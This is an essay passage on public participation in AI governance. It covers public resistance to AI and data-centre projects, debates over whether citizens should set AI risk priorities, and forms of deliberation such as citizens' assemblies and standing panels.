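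James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, gave another reason for the 2025 forum, saying "we're building trust". Trust may be a fair result if the companies act on what they hear. But if a forum raises trust and the products don't change, the company has gained the benefit expected under the deficit model, through discussion instead of a leaflet. In the Swiss questionnaire, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and about 2% in social media companies, so Meta has more to gain from a forum's good reputation than Stanford does.

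Sponsorship probably affected which questions were asked more than how participants answered them. Stanford used independent advisers and control groups, and participants sometimes turned against practices likely to benefit a sponsor, such as the undisclosed use of their conversations. But the 2023 agenda had no proposal on whether Meta should release chatbots at all. The Swiss members, by contrast, chose their own issues and asked for a levy on AI providers that destroy jobs.

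## Public resistance that changed or stopped AI projects

Brian Wynne, the critic of the deficit model, uses the term "uninvited participation" for actions such as protests, lawsuits, boycotts and votes against councillors, in which people choose the subject and timing themselves. When a company or government invites the public to discuss AI, it usually makes those choices. Since 2017, uninvited participation has stopped or changed several projects that used AI or simpler algorithms, often alongside other pressures.

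### Toronto's smart district

In October 2017, the public agency Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district on 12 acres of former industrial land. The company proposed timber buildings, heated pavements and sensors that would collect data on traffic, energy use and how people moved around.

Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned a year later after learning that other firms in the district might not have to strip identifying details from the data they collected. In February 2019 the *Toronto Star* reported that the company wanted a share of the property taxes from a much larger area. Residents founded the Block Sidewalk campaign that month, and a civil liberties group sued in April. In October Waterfront Toronto made the company give up its plans for 190 acres and its proposed trust for managing the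 data.

Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, saying that the economic uncertainty of the pandemic had made it impossible to develop the 12 acres profitably without sacrificing core parts of the plan. The pandemic did hurt the project, but the company had already lost the larger area, where it expected to earn more, because of opposition. In 2022 Waterfront Toronto chose other developers, who planned housing without the data collection.

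### England's exam grades

England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. The predictions were well above previous years' results, so Ofqual adjusted them with a statistical model that did not use machine learning.

The formula started from a school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. At a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade in chemistry, even an exceptional student was unlikely to get one. Pupils in very small classes kept the grades their teachers had predicted, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

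On 13 August students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The formula had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' predictions. Students protested outside the education ministry, and on 17 August the government let them keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. The following year teachers set the grades without a formula, and exams returned in 2022.

Ofqual had consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses, which broadly supported adjusting the grades. But it published the full method only on results day. Many people who agree that grades should be comparable between years would object to a rule that limits a student's grade because of how older pupils at her school did. Learning more about the formula gave them more reason to object, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

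### The Dutch benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The model could give a parent a higher risk score for not having Dutch nationality. When officials found even a small mistake, such as a missing signature, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they didn't have, and some lost their homes.

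A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws spent years uncovering what had happened. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. That December a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election.

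The resignation had limited effect. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election and formed another government, and the tax authority had already stopped using the model. The more lasting results were compensation of at least €30,000 for each affected parent, a public register of government algorithms and a new supervisory role for the data protection authority.

Officials also interpreted the law harshly, and the highest administrative court allowed this until 2019. A fairer algorithm would have selected different families for the same treatment, so objecting only to the algorithm would have missed much of the injustice.

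Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued over SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to predict welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system because people could not check how it worked. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a broader law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", which covers data sharing between agencies.

### Police face recognition

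In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but no more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The study led people to ask whether systems that match faces to police photographs, a different task, were also less accurate for some groups. Civil rights groups and some Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling its face recognition to police, and for two years it refused.

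After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, millions of people joined protests against police racism. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM said it would no longer sell general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely.

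These decisions changed who sold the technology, but many police forces kept using it. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC stayed in the market. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for some crimes. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that included face matching.

### The fight over data centres

In 2026, data centres, which house the computers that run AI, became the main target of resistance to AI in the United States. People object to their electricity and water use, their noise, and the risk of higher bills. Three organisations track the projects that local opposition has disrupted.

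| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The Heatmap Pro figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The Data Center Watch figures come from its own *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The figure from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, was seven for the same quarter of 2025, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

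Most of the 75 projects were probably only delayed. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) counted only cancellations and found just over 20 in the first few months of the year. The fall from 75 to 16 in the table therefore reflects a stricter definition as well as any real change.

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects canceled in the third quarter, McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double*. They formally rejected seven and ended four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

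The largest project to fail was the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which would have put 22 million square feet of buildings next to a Civil War battlefield. It also shows that opponents may have to try many ways to stop a project. In June 2023 the chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost her party's primary to a candidate who opposed it. The outgoing board still approved the rezoning that December, shortly before the new members took office.

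Opponents then went to court. Judges cancelled the rezoning after a dispute over whether the county had given the public proper notice (All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026)). The developer QTS ended the project on 2 July 2026 (Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026)). The court left in place the county's broader plan, which had opened the area to data centres, so a developer could in principle apply again. Five days after QTS withdrew, the county board unanimously rejected plans for data centres on another site of nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026)).

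### New York's one-year pause

In May 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" on data centres. On 14 July she ordered one, the first to cover a whole state, and then made it central to her re-election campaign (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The state legislature had passed a stricter bill between her statement and the order.

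The order suspends certain state environmental approvals for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to DWT's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). It does not directly forbid construction. The suspension lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on energy, water and noise and write new rules. Hochul also wants developers to supply their own power or pay extra for it, and to give communities about $1 million for each megawatt.

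The legislature's bill would apply from 20 megawatts and would require data centres to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. It had not yet reached the governor in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's version, which suggests its members expect to be able to build under the new rules.

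New York's pause on new hyperscale data centres has changed the timing of projects and may change the rules, but the state was never a major location for data centres. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia. The pause does not apply to centres smaller than 50 megawatts.

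### Other explanations

England's 2020 exam-grading formula is the clearest example of resistance causing a change. The government defended the formula until four days after the results, then dropped it while students were protesting and preparing legal action. Scotland had reversed a similar policy six days earlier after protests. No budget problem or company decision explains the timing, though the government may also have realised that the formula was unfair.

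In New York, Hochul needed votes in November, which gave her a reason to follow public opinion rather than being a separate explanation for the pause. A Siena University poll in August found that voters supported the pause by two to one. Yet only 2% of likely voters in an October Quinnipiac poll called data centres their most important issue, so the pause probably decided few votes. She won by about 20 points in a year when Democrats did well nationally. *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (Campbell, 2026) quotes a political scientist who doubts that the result shows what voters wanted from her in particular.

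Companies often have several reasons to withdraw. Fortune (2026) reports that one developer abandoned a 250-megawatt data centre in North Carolina and blamed zoning changes, after residents had protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings. If the protests led to the zoning changes, both explain the withdrawal. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes delays to limited power and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition, and cites a forecast that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis accepts that some projects are late but disputes that delays are so widespread.

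Business strategy also influenced the companies' decisions on face recognition. IBM was a small supplier, so it gave up little by leaving the market, and Microsoft had already been calling for the federal law it set as a condition. The timing still suggests that the protests prompted the decisions, since Amazon and Microsoft had both faced criticism for years but acted within the same week.

Counting only the projects that people stopped also exaggerates the power of resistance, because journalists write more about cancelled data centres than about those that open on schedule. The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 are about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect US data centres to need by 2035, but the figures cover different periods, so they don't give a failure rate. To find one, researchers would have to follow every project announced in a given year, record which ones met opposition,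 and compare the outcomes after allowing for cost and access to electricity.

### Mistaken and well-informed objections

Some opponents of AI projects are wrong about the facts. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compared the water needs of a planned Google data centre in Chile with those of the local population, but a unit error made the ratio about a thousand times too high. She later corrected it. A reader who opposed the project only because of that figure should have reconsidered after the correction, as the deficit model predicts.

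But residents had objected to the data centre's water use years before the book came out, so correcting the error would not have removed their reason for objecting. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. This is a rare case in which resistance changed a design.

Some people in Toronto feared that Google would use the sensors to sell advertising, which Sidewalk Labs said it would not do. Others objected to the company's tax plan, which it had not announced. A clearer explanation might have eased the fears about advertising, but disclosure of the tax plan turned many people against it.

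Accurate information can also become outdated. The best face recognition systems have become much more accurate since 2018, so an objection based only on errors is weaker now. But someone who objects to police being able to identify everyone at a demonstration has more reason to worry as the systems improve.

Only 8% of people who oppose data centres live near one, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026), so opponents often have no local data centre to be misinformed about. The rest may be thinking of their electricity bills or, as the University of Virginia's survey experiment suggested, of the AI industry as a whole.

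### The price of relying on resistance

Resistance usually comes late because people can't easily protest against a system they don't know about. Dutch parents spent years repaying money before the public learned how officials had selected them. Upstream engagement is meant to find such problems before they harm anyone.

Public resistance also favours people who are organised. The English students were numerous, all received their results on the same morning, and had parents who vote. The government gave way within days. The Dutch families were scattered, many were immigrants or poor, and the parents each thought at first that they alone had made a mistake.

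Stopping a project in one place may move the harm elsewhere. A developer who can't build in New York can look for a state with cheaper land and weaker rules, just as police who can't buy from Amazon can buy from Clearview AI. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund raised a similar concern about neighbouring municipalities having different rules and argued for statewide standards.

Opponents can also block projects that other people want. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it would have stopped a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026)). The head of a plumbers' union said New York's pause would destroy well-paid jobs. Protesting against a site doesn't involve weighing these losses against the gains, and the organisers have no duty to do so.

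### Why people resist anyway

The main argument for uninvited participation is that it can stop a project, while most invited exercises can only advise. Sidewalk Labs said more than 20,000 people had taken part in its consultations, but it gave up its plan for 190 acres after a leak, a campaign and a lawsuit. Ofqual kept its grading formula after a consultation, then dropped it within four days when students protested. Opponents can also sue, and a court can cancel a permit without the developer's consent.

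A veto can stop a system without providing a good replacement. In England, it restored teachers' grades that were too generous, and the share of A-levels at the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38% in 2020. Some universities had too many qualified students and asked some to wait a year. Members of a mini-public could have compared several ways of awarding grades, including the effects on students who were not protesting, but only if Ofqual had shown them the formula in time.

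The two kinds of participation can also help each other. Officials have more reason to answer an assembly if they expect that ignoring it will lead to a lawsuit or a lost election. Resistance can create time for discussion. New York's pause gives the state until July 2027 at the latest to write its rules, and a representative group of residents could spend part of that year considering what a data centre should have to pay, where it should go, and whether some areas should have none.

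## Should the public help set AI risk priorities?

In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for letting the public help make decisions about risk. People have a right to a say in what affects them, their judgments improve the decision, and they are more likely to accept a decision they helped to make. A government could agree with any one of these and reject the others. Each leads to a different role for the public in setting AI risk priorities, which means deciding which harms from AI get attention, money and rules first, and how much of each risk is tolerable.

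### The right to a say

*Forward-looking activities*, a review of a European method for consulting citizens about future research, summarises one argument for public involvement as the view that the public is best qualified to decide matters that concern its own interests. On this view, an official who thinks a resident misunderstands her interests may try to persuade her but may not decide for her. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino complained that public participation often came too late and served merely to identify likely opponents. He wanted citizens to help set priorities while decisions were still taking shape.

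Many AI risks fall on people who would not be consulted. A woman can judge how much of her own privacy she would give up for a more useful chatbot, but she has no special insight into what a worker in another country, or someone born in 2080, would be willing to risk. The right to a say means that everyone affected should be heard, but it doesn't entitle one group to decide for the rest. It also leaves open what kind of say people should have, and some would argue that voting already gives them one.

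### Better decisions

Evans and Plows argue in *Discriminating Citizens* that the lay people who seem to have improved technical decisions in two famous cases were unrecognised experts, who had learned from long experience instead of earning a degree. In one case, sheep farmers in north-west England challenged what government scientists told them about radioactive fallout. In the other, AIDS activists challenged how scientists tested drugs. On this view, a regulator who wants better facts about AI should look for a nurse who has worked with a diagnostic system or a parent whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. A random sample of residents would probably include neither.

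People without special knowledge can still notice that officials are asking the wrong question. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the bodies that advise the US government on science, describes a proposal to build a soil decontamination plant in Chester, a poor industrial city in Pennsylvania. The state planned to estimate how much risk the plant would add. Residents replied that they already lived with two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several toxic sites, and that adding another polluting site was unfair. The regional office of the federal environmental agency agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole.

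An AI regulator could make the same mistake as the state by judging a hiring program only slightly biased and overlooking that an applicant may face the same program at every employer in town.

### Acceptance

If an agency involves the public only to win acceptance, it has the same aim as the deficit model. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) warn in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* that institutions may use engagement to gain trust for an approach they have already chosen. Andy Stirling argues in *“Opening up” and “closing down”* that expert analysis can be used to justify a decision just as easily as public engagement can.

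But participation can also raise acceptance by changing what people are asked to accept. In a survey of five Massachusetts towns that Fiorino discusses, offers of compensation barely made residents more willing to take a hazardous waste facility. The most effective proposal let local officials and citizens inspect the site regularly. In Wyoming, good information and a chance to take part in decisions worked better than compensation. These were surveys, so people might have reacted differently to a real site. Still, letting residents inspect a facility makes it safer, which gives them a reason to change their minds.

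To find out whether a sponsor wants only acceptance or believes people have a right to a say, we can ask whether it would still consult them if it expected opposition to rise. In Britain's GM debate, the recruited groups became more worried as they learned more. A ministry that wanted only acceptance would have regretted holding the groups.

### Facts and values in a risk priority

Setting a priority involves factual questions about how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how much a given measure would reduce it. It also involves questions of value, such as whose harm counts, what benefit would justify the risk, and how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against smaller harms that happen all the time.

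Suppose that one AI risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, while another kills 1,000 people every year. In both cases the expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

People could agree on every figure and still set different priorities. A regulator who cares only about expected deaths would treat the risks as equal and spend money wherever it prevented more deaths. Someone else might put the catastrophe first because a country may never recover from it. A third person might start with the frequent deaths because those victims are certain to die if nobody acts.

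Fiorino (1989) argues in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis* that experts and the public often disagree about risks because the public also cares about what a hazard does to a community. People worry more about a waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, although radon is more dangerous. He argues that this isn't irrational, because a waste site can divide a community in a way that radon doesn't.

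Some people who worry more about a waste site than about radon may not know how dangerous radon is. We could tell them and then ask again which worries them more. Those who still chose the waste site would be using different criteria, as Fiorino thinks. If others tested their basements, they would have lacked information, as the deficit model predicts.

In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis also doubts that richer values explain most of these disputes. In his view, people often see the danger in a choice without seeing what they would give up by being cautious. If he is right, a panel that had to divide a fixed budget among several AI risks would often reach different answers from people polled about each risk separately.

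### When experts disagree

One simple approach would be to let experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. In 1994 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended separating facts from values in studies of risk. Shrader-Frechette, in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, saw some benefit in this because it protects the science from politics, but she thought it also seemed to weaken the public's claim to take part.

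The separation is hard to maintain, because experts make choices before they measure anything. A toxicologist can study dioxins, a small family of poisons, or the thousands of chlorine compounds that include them, and the National Academies note that the choice matters greatly to the chemical industry. Regulators also use terms such as "acceptable risk", which require a value judgment to apply, according to *The Political Literacy of Experts* (2020).

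Estimates of the risk from advanced AI depend even more on judgment, because there are no past disasters to count. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5%. Other researchers, chosen at random from the same survey, estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first, but the change in wording apparently doubled the estimate.

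Experts who study the same systems expect very different futures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people could keep control of it with familiar methods such as audits and monitoring. They disagree partly about how careful companies will be and how quickly governments will react, and people outside computer science also know something about that.

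In the example above, if experts' estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, expected deaths would range from 10,000 a year to 10, so whoever chose the estimate would largely set the priority. Disagreement among experts also makes it easier for people to keep the views they started with. Fiorino describes Dorothy Nelkin's studies of disputes over a nuclear plant in New York State and a runway in Boston, where people trusted whichever experts supported their side.

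### What the public says it fears

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser reports that this included 38% who were very concerned. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

The 73% is compatible with most researchers' forecasts. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5%, like the median researcher, would have good reason to be very concerned. The answers show that most people don't regard the risk as negligible, but not how large they think it is.

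Surveys that find people think a risk is likely don't show that they want it dealt with first. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. The title's "don't care" overstates this, because a voter may care a great deal but believe that nobody she could vote for would make a difference.

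Polls can give officials only a broad idea of what people want, a limit Frazier (2026) mentions when discussing regulation in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Quinnipiac's pollsters found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. But officials can't decide how to divide a budget from that comparison alone, because measures against one risk may be far cheaper or work far better than measures against the other.

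### The expertise objection

Opponents of a public role say that most people don't know enough to judge AI risks. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, argues that residents should decide the objectives and the acceptable risks, and that experts should work within those limits. Residents would not need to choose technical settings.

Evans and Plows go further and see lay people's lack of involvement as an advantage. Campaigners and scientists have already committed to a view, but a panel of residents who start out undecided can hear both groups and judge them with ordinary skills, such as noticing when a witness stands to gain or changes his story. The panel needs to work out which experts to believe on which points, but its members don't need to become experts themselves.

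Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, goes further and argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of very able people who think alike, because its members make different mistakes. An older theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet helps show the strength and weakness of this kind of argument. If each of 41 people independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 10% if each person has only a 40% chance.

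Members of a mini-public usually read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses, so they may all make the same mistake, and the organiser's choice of witnesses is very important. Experts now disagree widely about AI, so the panel should hear from several sides and learn why they differ. It could then set a priority that makes sense under more than one estimate of the risk, such as funding tests that would show which estimate was closer.

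### Cost and the loudest voices

Participation takes time and money, and organised groups have more of both. Fiorino reviewed American experience with participation since the 1960s and found that it favoured people who had resources, the most to lose or the strongest feelings. The National Academies warn that participation can also help anyone who gains from delay. In AI, that could be a company that wants to postpone a rule or an opponent who hopes a developer will give up.

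*The urban right to AI* replies that cities already pay to consult people about roads and buildings, and that spending on consultation about AI should depend on how serious the risk is. It says cities should compare that spending with the damage a harmful system would do, including lost trust and the cost of repairs. Consultation is reasonable for a system like the Dutch benefits model but would be excessive for a program that sorts a library's email.

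Choosing people by lot and paying them keeps the most vocal groups from filling the seats, but those chosen can still decline. The organisers of the Swiss assembly could balance its members by age, education and politics, but not by willingness to give up four days to discuss AI.

### Who already has the authority

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that much of the enthusiasm for public participation in AI is misplaced. He says participation meets no real need for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. He also says it uses resources in a way that causes injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. He would rather make government agencies more democratic.

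Others who favour participation accept part of this. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on the possibilities of participatory AI, argues that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to some decisions, and that matters such as the use of force in law enforcement need a stronger source of legitimacy than a workshop can provide.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. They concede that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it too early.

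Himmelreich's point about duplication is strongest when a parliament is deciding the question. AI companies set many priorities themselves, such as which dangers to test for and how long to delay a release. A legislature has the authority to take over those decisions, but until it does, public participation in them doesn't duplicate its work. This may be an argument for legislation rather than for panels. But a panel could advise a regulator, which would then have to give reasons for its decision. That would be one way to make an agency more democratic, so Himmelreich need not object to it.

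### The people who were not chosen

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide. Supporters say that a mini-public mirrors the population and that discussion improves its members' opinions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that if discussion changes those opinions, the members no longer mirror what everyone else thinks. Letting them decide would require the rest of the population to defer blindly to strangers they did not choose and cannot remove.

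In the Norwegian deliberative poll, for example, participants came to support using AI in parole decisions, while the control group remained slightly opposed. If the decision had been up to the participants, they could have approved a system that the average Norwegian still opposed.

Landemore replies that elections have a similar problem, because voters also have to obey representatives they voted against. Elections also favour people who are confident, wealthy and well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that people chosen by lot can be genuine representatives, and in 2026 she made a proposal for frontier AI. She agrees that a lottery alone does not give an assembly authority. A majority of the whole population could do so, for instance by voting in a referendum to create the assembly.

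Lafont can answer that voters can remove a politician at the next election but have no similar power over panel members, who leave when their work is done. Landemore would hold panels accountable through open proceedings, regular replacement of members and other citizens' right to force a wider vote. These safeguards would help, but most people would have to follow the panel's work to use them.

There is less disagreement about panels that only advise. Lafont thinks mini-publics can warn people about an issue early, or give them reasons to challenge what most people believe. For AI risks, this would mean publishing a panel's reasoning along with its ranking, so that people who were not there could judge the argument for themselves.

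### When an informed public still says no

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 valid disability claims, while human officials wrongly refuse 60. A mini-public studies and accepts this evidence but still rejects the system, because its members want a person to look at each case and answer for the decision. If the government follows their advice, 20 more of every 1,000 people with valid claims will be denied money they are owed.

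The deficit model attributes public opposition to ignorance. If a panel still objected after its briefing, someone who believed the model would explain the evidence again. This is sensible once or twice, but someone who treats every objection as proof of ignorance can never find out that they are wrong. A sponsor who wanted only acceptance would look for a different panel or a more favorable briefing.

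Someone who values participation because it improves decisions would ask whether the panel had noticed something missing from the error rates. Perhaps an official's mistakes are easy to appeal and the system's are not, so the system's 40 wrong refusals could do more damage than the official's 60. If the panel had no such reason, this person would give the panel's refusal less weight.

The right to a say gives the refusal more weight, but it also matters who bears the consequences. The National Academies describe a similar dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to protect teeth. Some opponents question the science, but they also object to losing individual choice. With AI, a hospital can often let each patient ask for a human doctor. A panel that rejected the hospital's system for everyone would take the choice away from patients who wanted the more accurate diagnosis.

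The government has to choose one disability benefits process for everyone, and most members of a random panel will never make a claim. Evans and Plows would leave the final judgment to citizens, with experts supplying the error rates. Himmelreich's position implies that a legislature or an accountable agency should decide. Lafont's implies that it should decide after the panel has made its reasons public. Landemore could accept the panel's refusal if voters had given the panel the power to refuse and could overrule it.

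The case is hardest when the claimants themselves want the system. They have the most at stake, so they have a stronger right to a say than the panel does. An organiser could reserve seats for claimants in advance, or ask them separately and report both answers. The government could also look for an option that neither group was offered, such as letting the system approve claims but requiring an official to review every refusal. That might prevent most of the 20 extra mistakes and still keep an official accountable to people.

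### Legitimacy and acceptance

*Forward-looking activities* describes the instrumental reason as making decisions more likely to be "legitimate and accepted", but a decision can be one without being the other. A process is legitimate if the people bound by the result have good reason to accept its authority, even if they dislike the result. Acceptance means only that they go along with the result.

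In 1965 British MPs voted to suspend the death penalty for murder, although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it. Opponents still had good reason to respect the vote, because MPs had debated the issue in public and voters could remove them at the next election.

By contrast, a 2020 consultation by England's exam regulator found broad support, but students had no chance to examine the formula that would decide their results. If approval were the only measure, the consultation would count as a success and the vote in Parliament as a failure.

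## Forms of deliberation that could set AI risk priorities

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) describes four jobs a government could give a citizens' assembly on AI. Members could decide how much risk society should bear and for what purpose, diagnose a technical failure, decide how to respond to an emergency, or review whether officials acted properly afterwards. Xiyue thinks ordinary people are well placed to judge values and review officials' conduct. Diagnosing a failure takes specialists, and sometimes information that would be dangerous to spread. Because an emergency leaves no time to deliberate, Xiyue would have an assembly set limits in advance and let officials act within them.

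### Five forms compared

Assemblies are one option among several, and the costs and times below are rough.

| Form | Question it can answer | Cost and time | Main weakness | AI risk decision it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | What harms have officials missed? | Low; two or three months | Organised groups can flood it | Drawing up the list of risks |
| Deliberative poll | Which option would people choose after hearing both sides? | Medium; months to prepare, a weekend to hold | Participants can't write their own options | Choosing how strict a proposed rule should be |
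| One-off citizens' assembly | What should the aims and limits be? | High; six months to a year | Members go home before anyone acts | How much catastrophic risk to tolerate, and for what benefit |
| Standing panel at a regulator or safety institute | How should the agency weigh one harm against another? | Medium, but every year | Members may come to think like the staff | Weights in a yearly ranking of risks |
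| Public members on a funding or release board | Should this grant or model go ahead, and on what conditions? | Low; a few paid posts | Experts outnumber them | Safety research grants and release conditions |

An open consultation is the easiest way to hear from people with direct experience of an AI system. It can't measure public opinion, and AI is making the number of responses on each side even less informative. Campaigners already use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures, according to David Altman's *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). The same tools could write ten thousand different letters to a regulator. Officials should read a consultation for harms and arguments they hadn't thought of, and ignore the totals.

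A deliberative poll measures opinion better than an assembly does, but an assembly has more freedom to change the question. Organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels worldwide, but they are slow and expensive, according to DemocracyNext, which promotes them. France's climate convention of 2019 and 2020 cost more than €5 million.

One precedent for a standing panel comes from Britain's health service. From 2002 the agency now called NICE, which decides which treatments are worth their cost, consulted a Citizens Council of 30 members on value judgments. In 2006 most members supported the "rule of rescue", the principle of trying to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even at very high cost. NICE declined to adopt it, explaining publicly that the money would no longer be available to treat other people. An AI safety institute could ask a similar panel how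 to compare a rare catastrophe with a common injury, and could also publicly disagree with its answer.

A standing panel might also review the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a "People's AI Constitution Council", though he leaves its details open.

Public members of a board vote on the decision itself. Two or three people can't be a representative sample of the public, so their authority has to come from the law that creates their seats. They could still be useful if each of them could demand a written explanation whenever the board approved a release over their objection.

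### Conditions a sponsor should accept in advance

The five questions for judging a public exercise can become conditions that a sponsor accepts before it starts, with one more about the mandate.

1. The sponsor publishes a mandate before it recruits anyone, saying which decision the panel will inform and whether the panel advises or decides. Emmanuel Macron promised to send the French climate convention's proposals forward "without filter", and many members felt betrayed when his government weakened them. A modest written promise is harder to use as publicity and easier to keep.
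2. The decision is still open. The sponsor lists the contracts, budgets and laws it has already settled, so that a company can't consult people on a release whose date it has fixed and later report that the public took part.
3. An independent body writes the briefing, and opponents of the sponsor's plan check it and appear as witnesses. Members can also call witnesses of their own. Otherwise a sponsor could shift opinion by leaving something out.
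4. "Stop" and "not yet" are among the options. People who choose "not yet" should say what evidence would change their minds. A choice between yes and no would have misrepresented the groups in Britain's GM debate that preferred a delay.
5. A named official replies by a set date and gives reasons for every refusal. The official then has to deal with what people said and can't simply thank them for saying it.
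6. Someone other than the sponsor checks a year or two later what changed. Otherwise a government can accept a recommendation, collect the credit and do nothing.

A sponsor that wants only approval will find most of these conditions inconvenient. If it refuses one of them, the public should ask why before taking the results seriously.

### What a duty to reply would involve

On 22 November 2026, about 150 people picked at random from all 27 EU member states finished three months of work on democratic resilience, with topics including AI, social media and crisis preparedness. They handed 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The notice gives no date for a reply.

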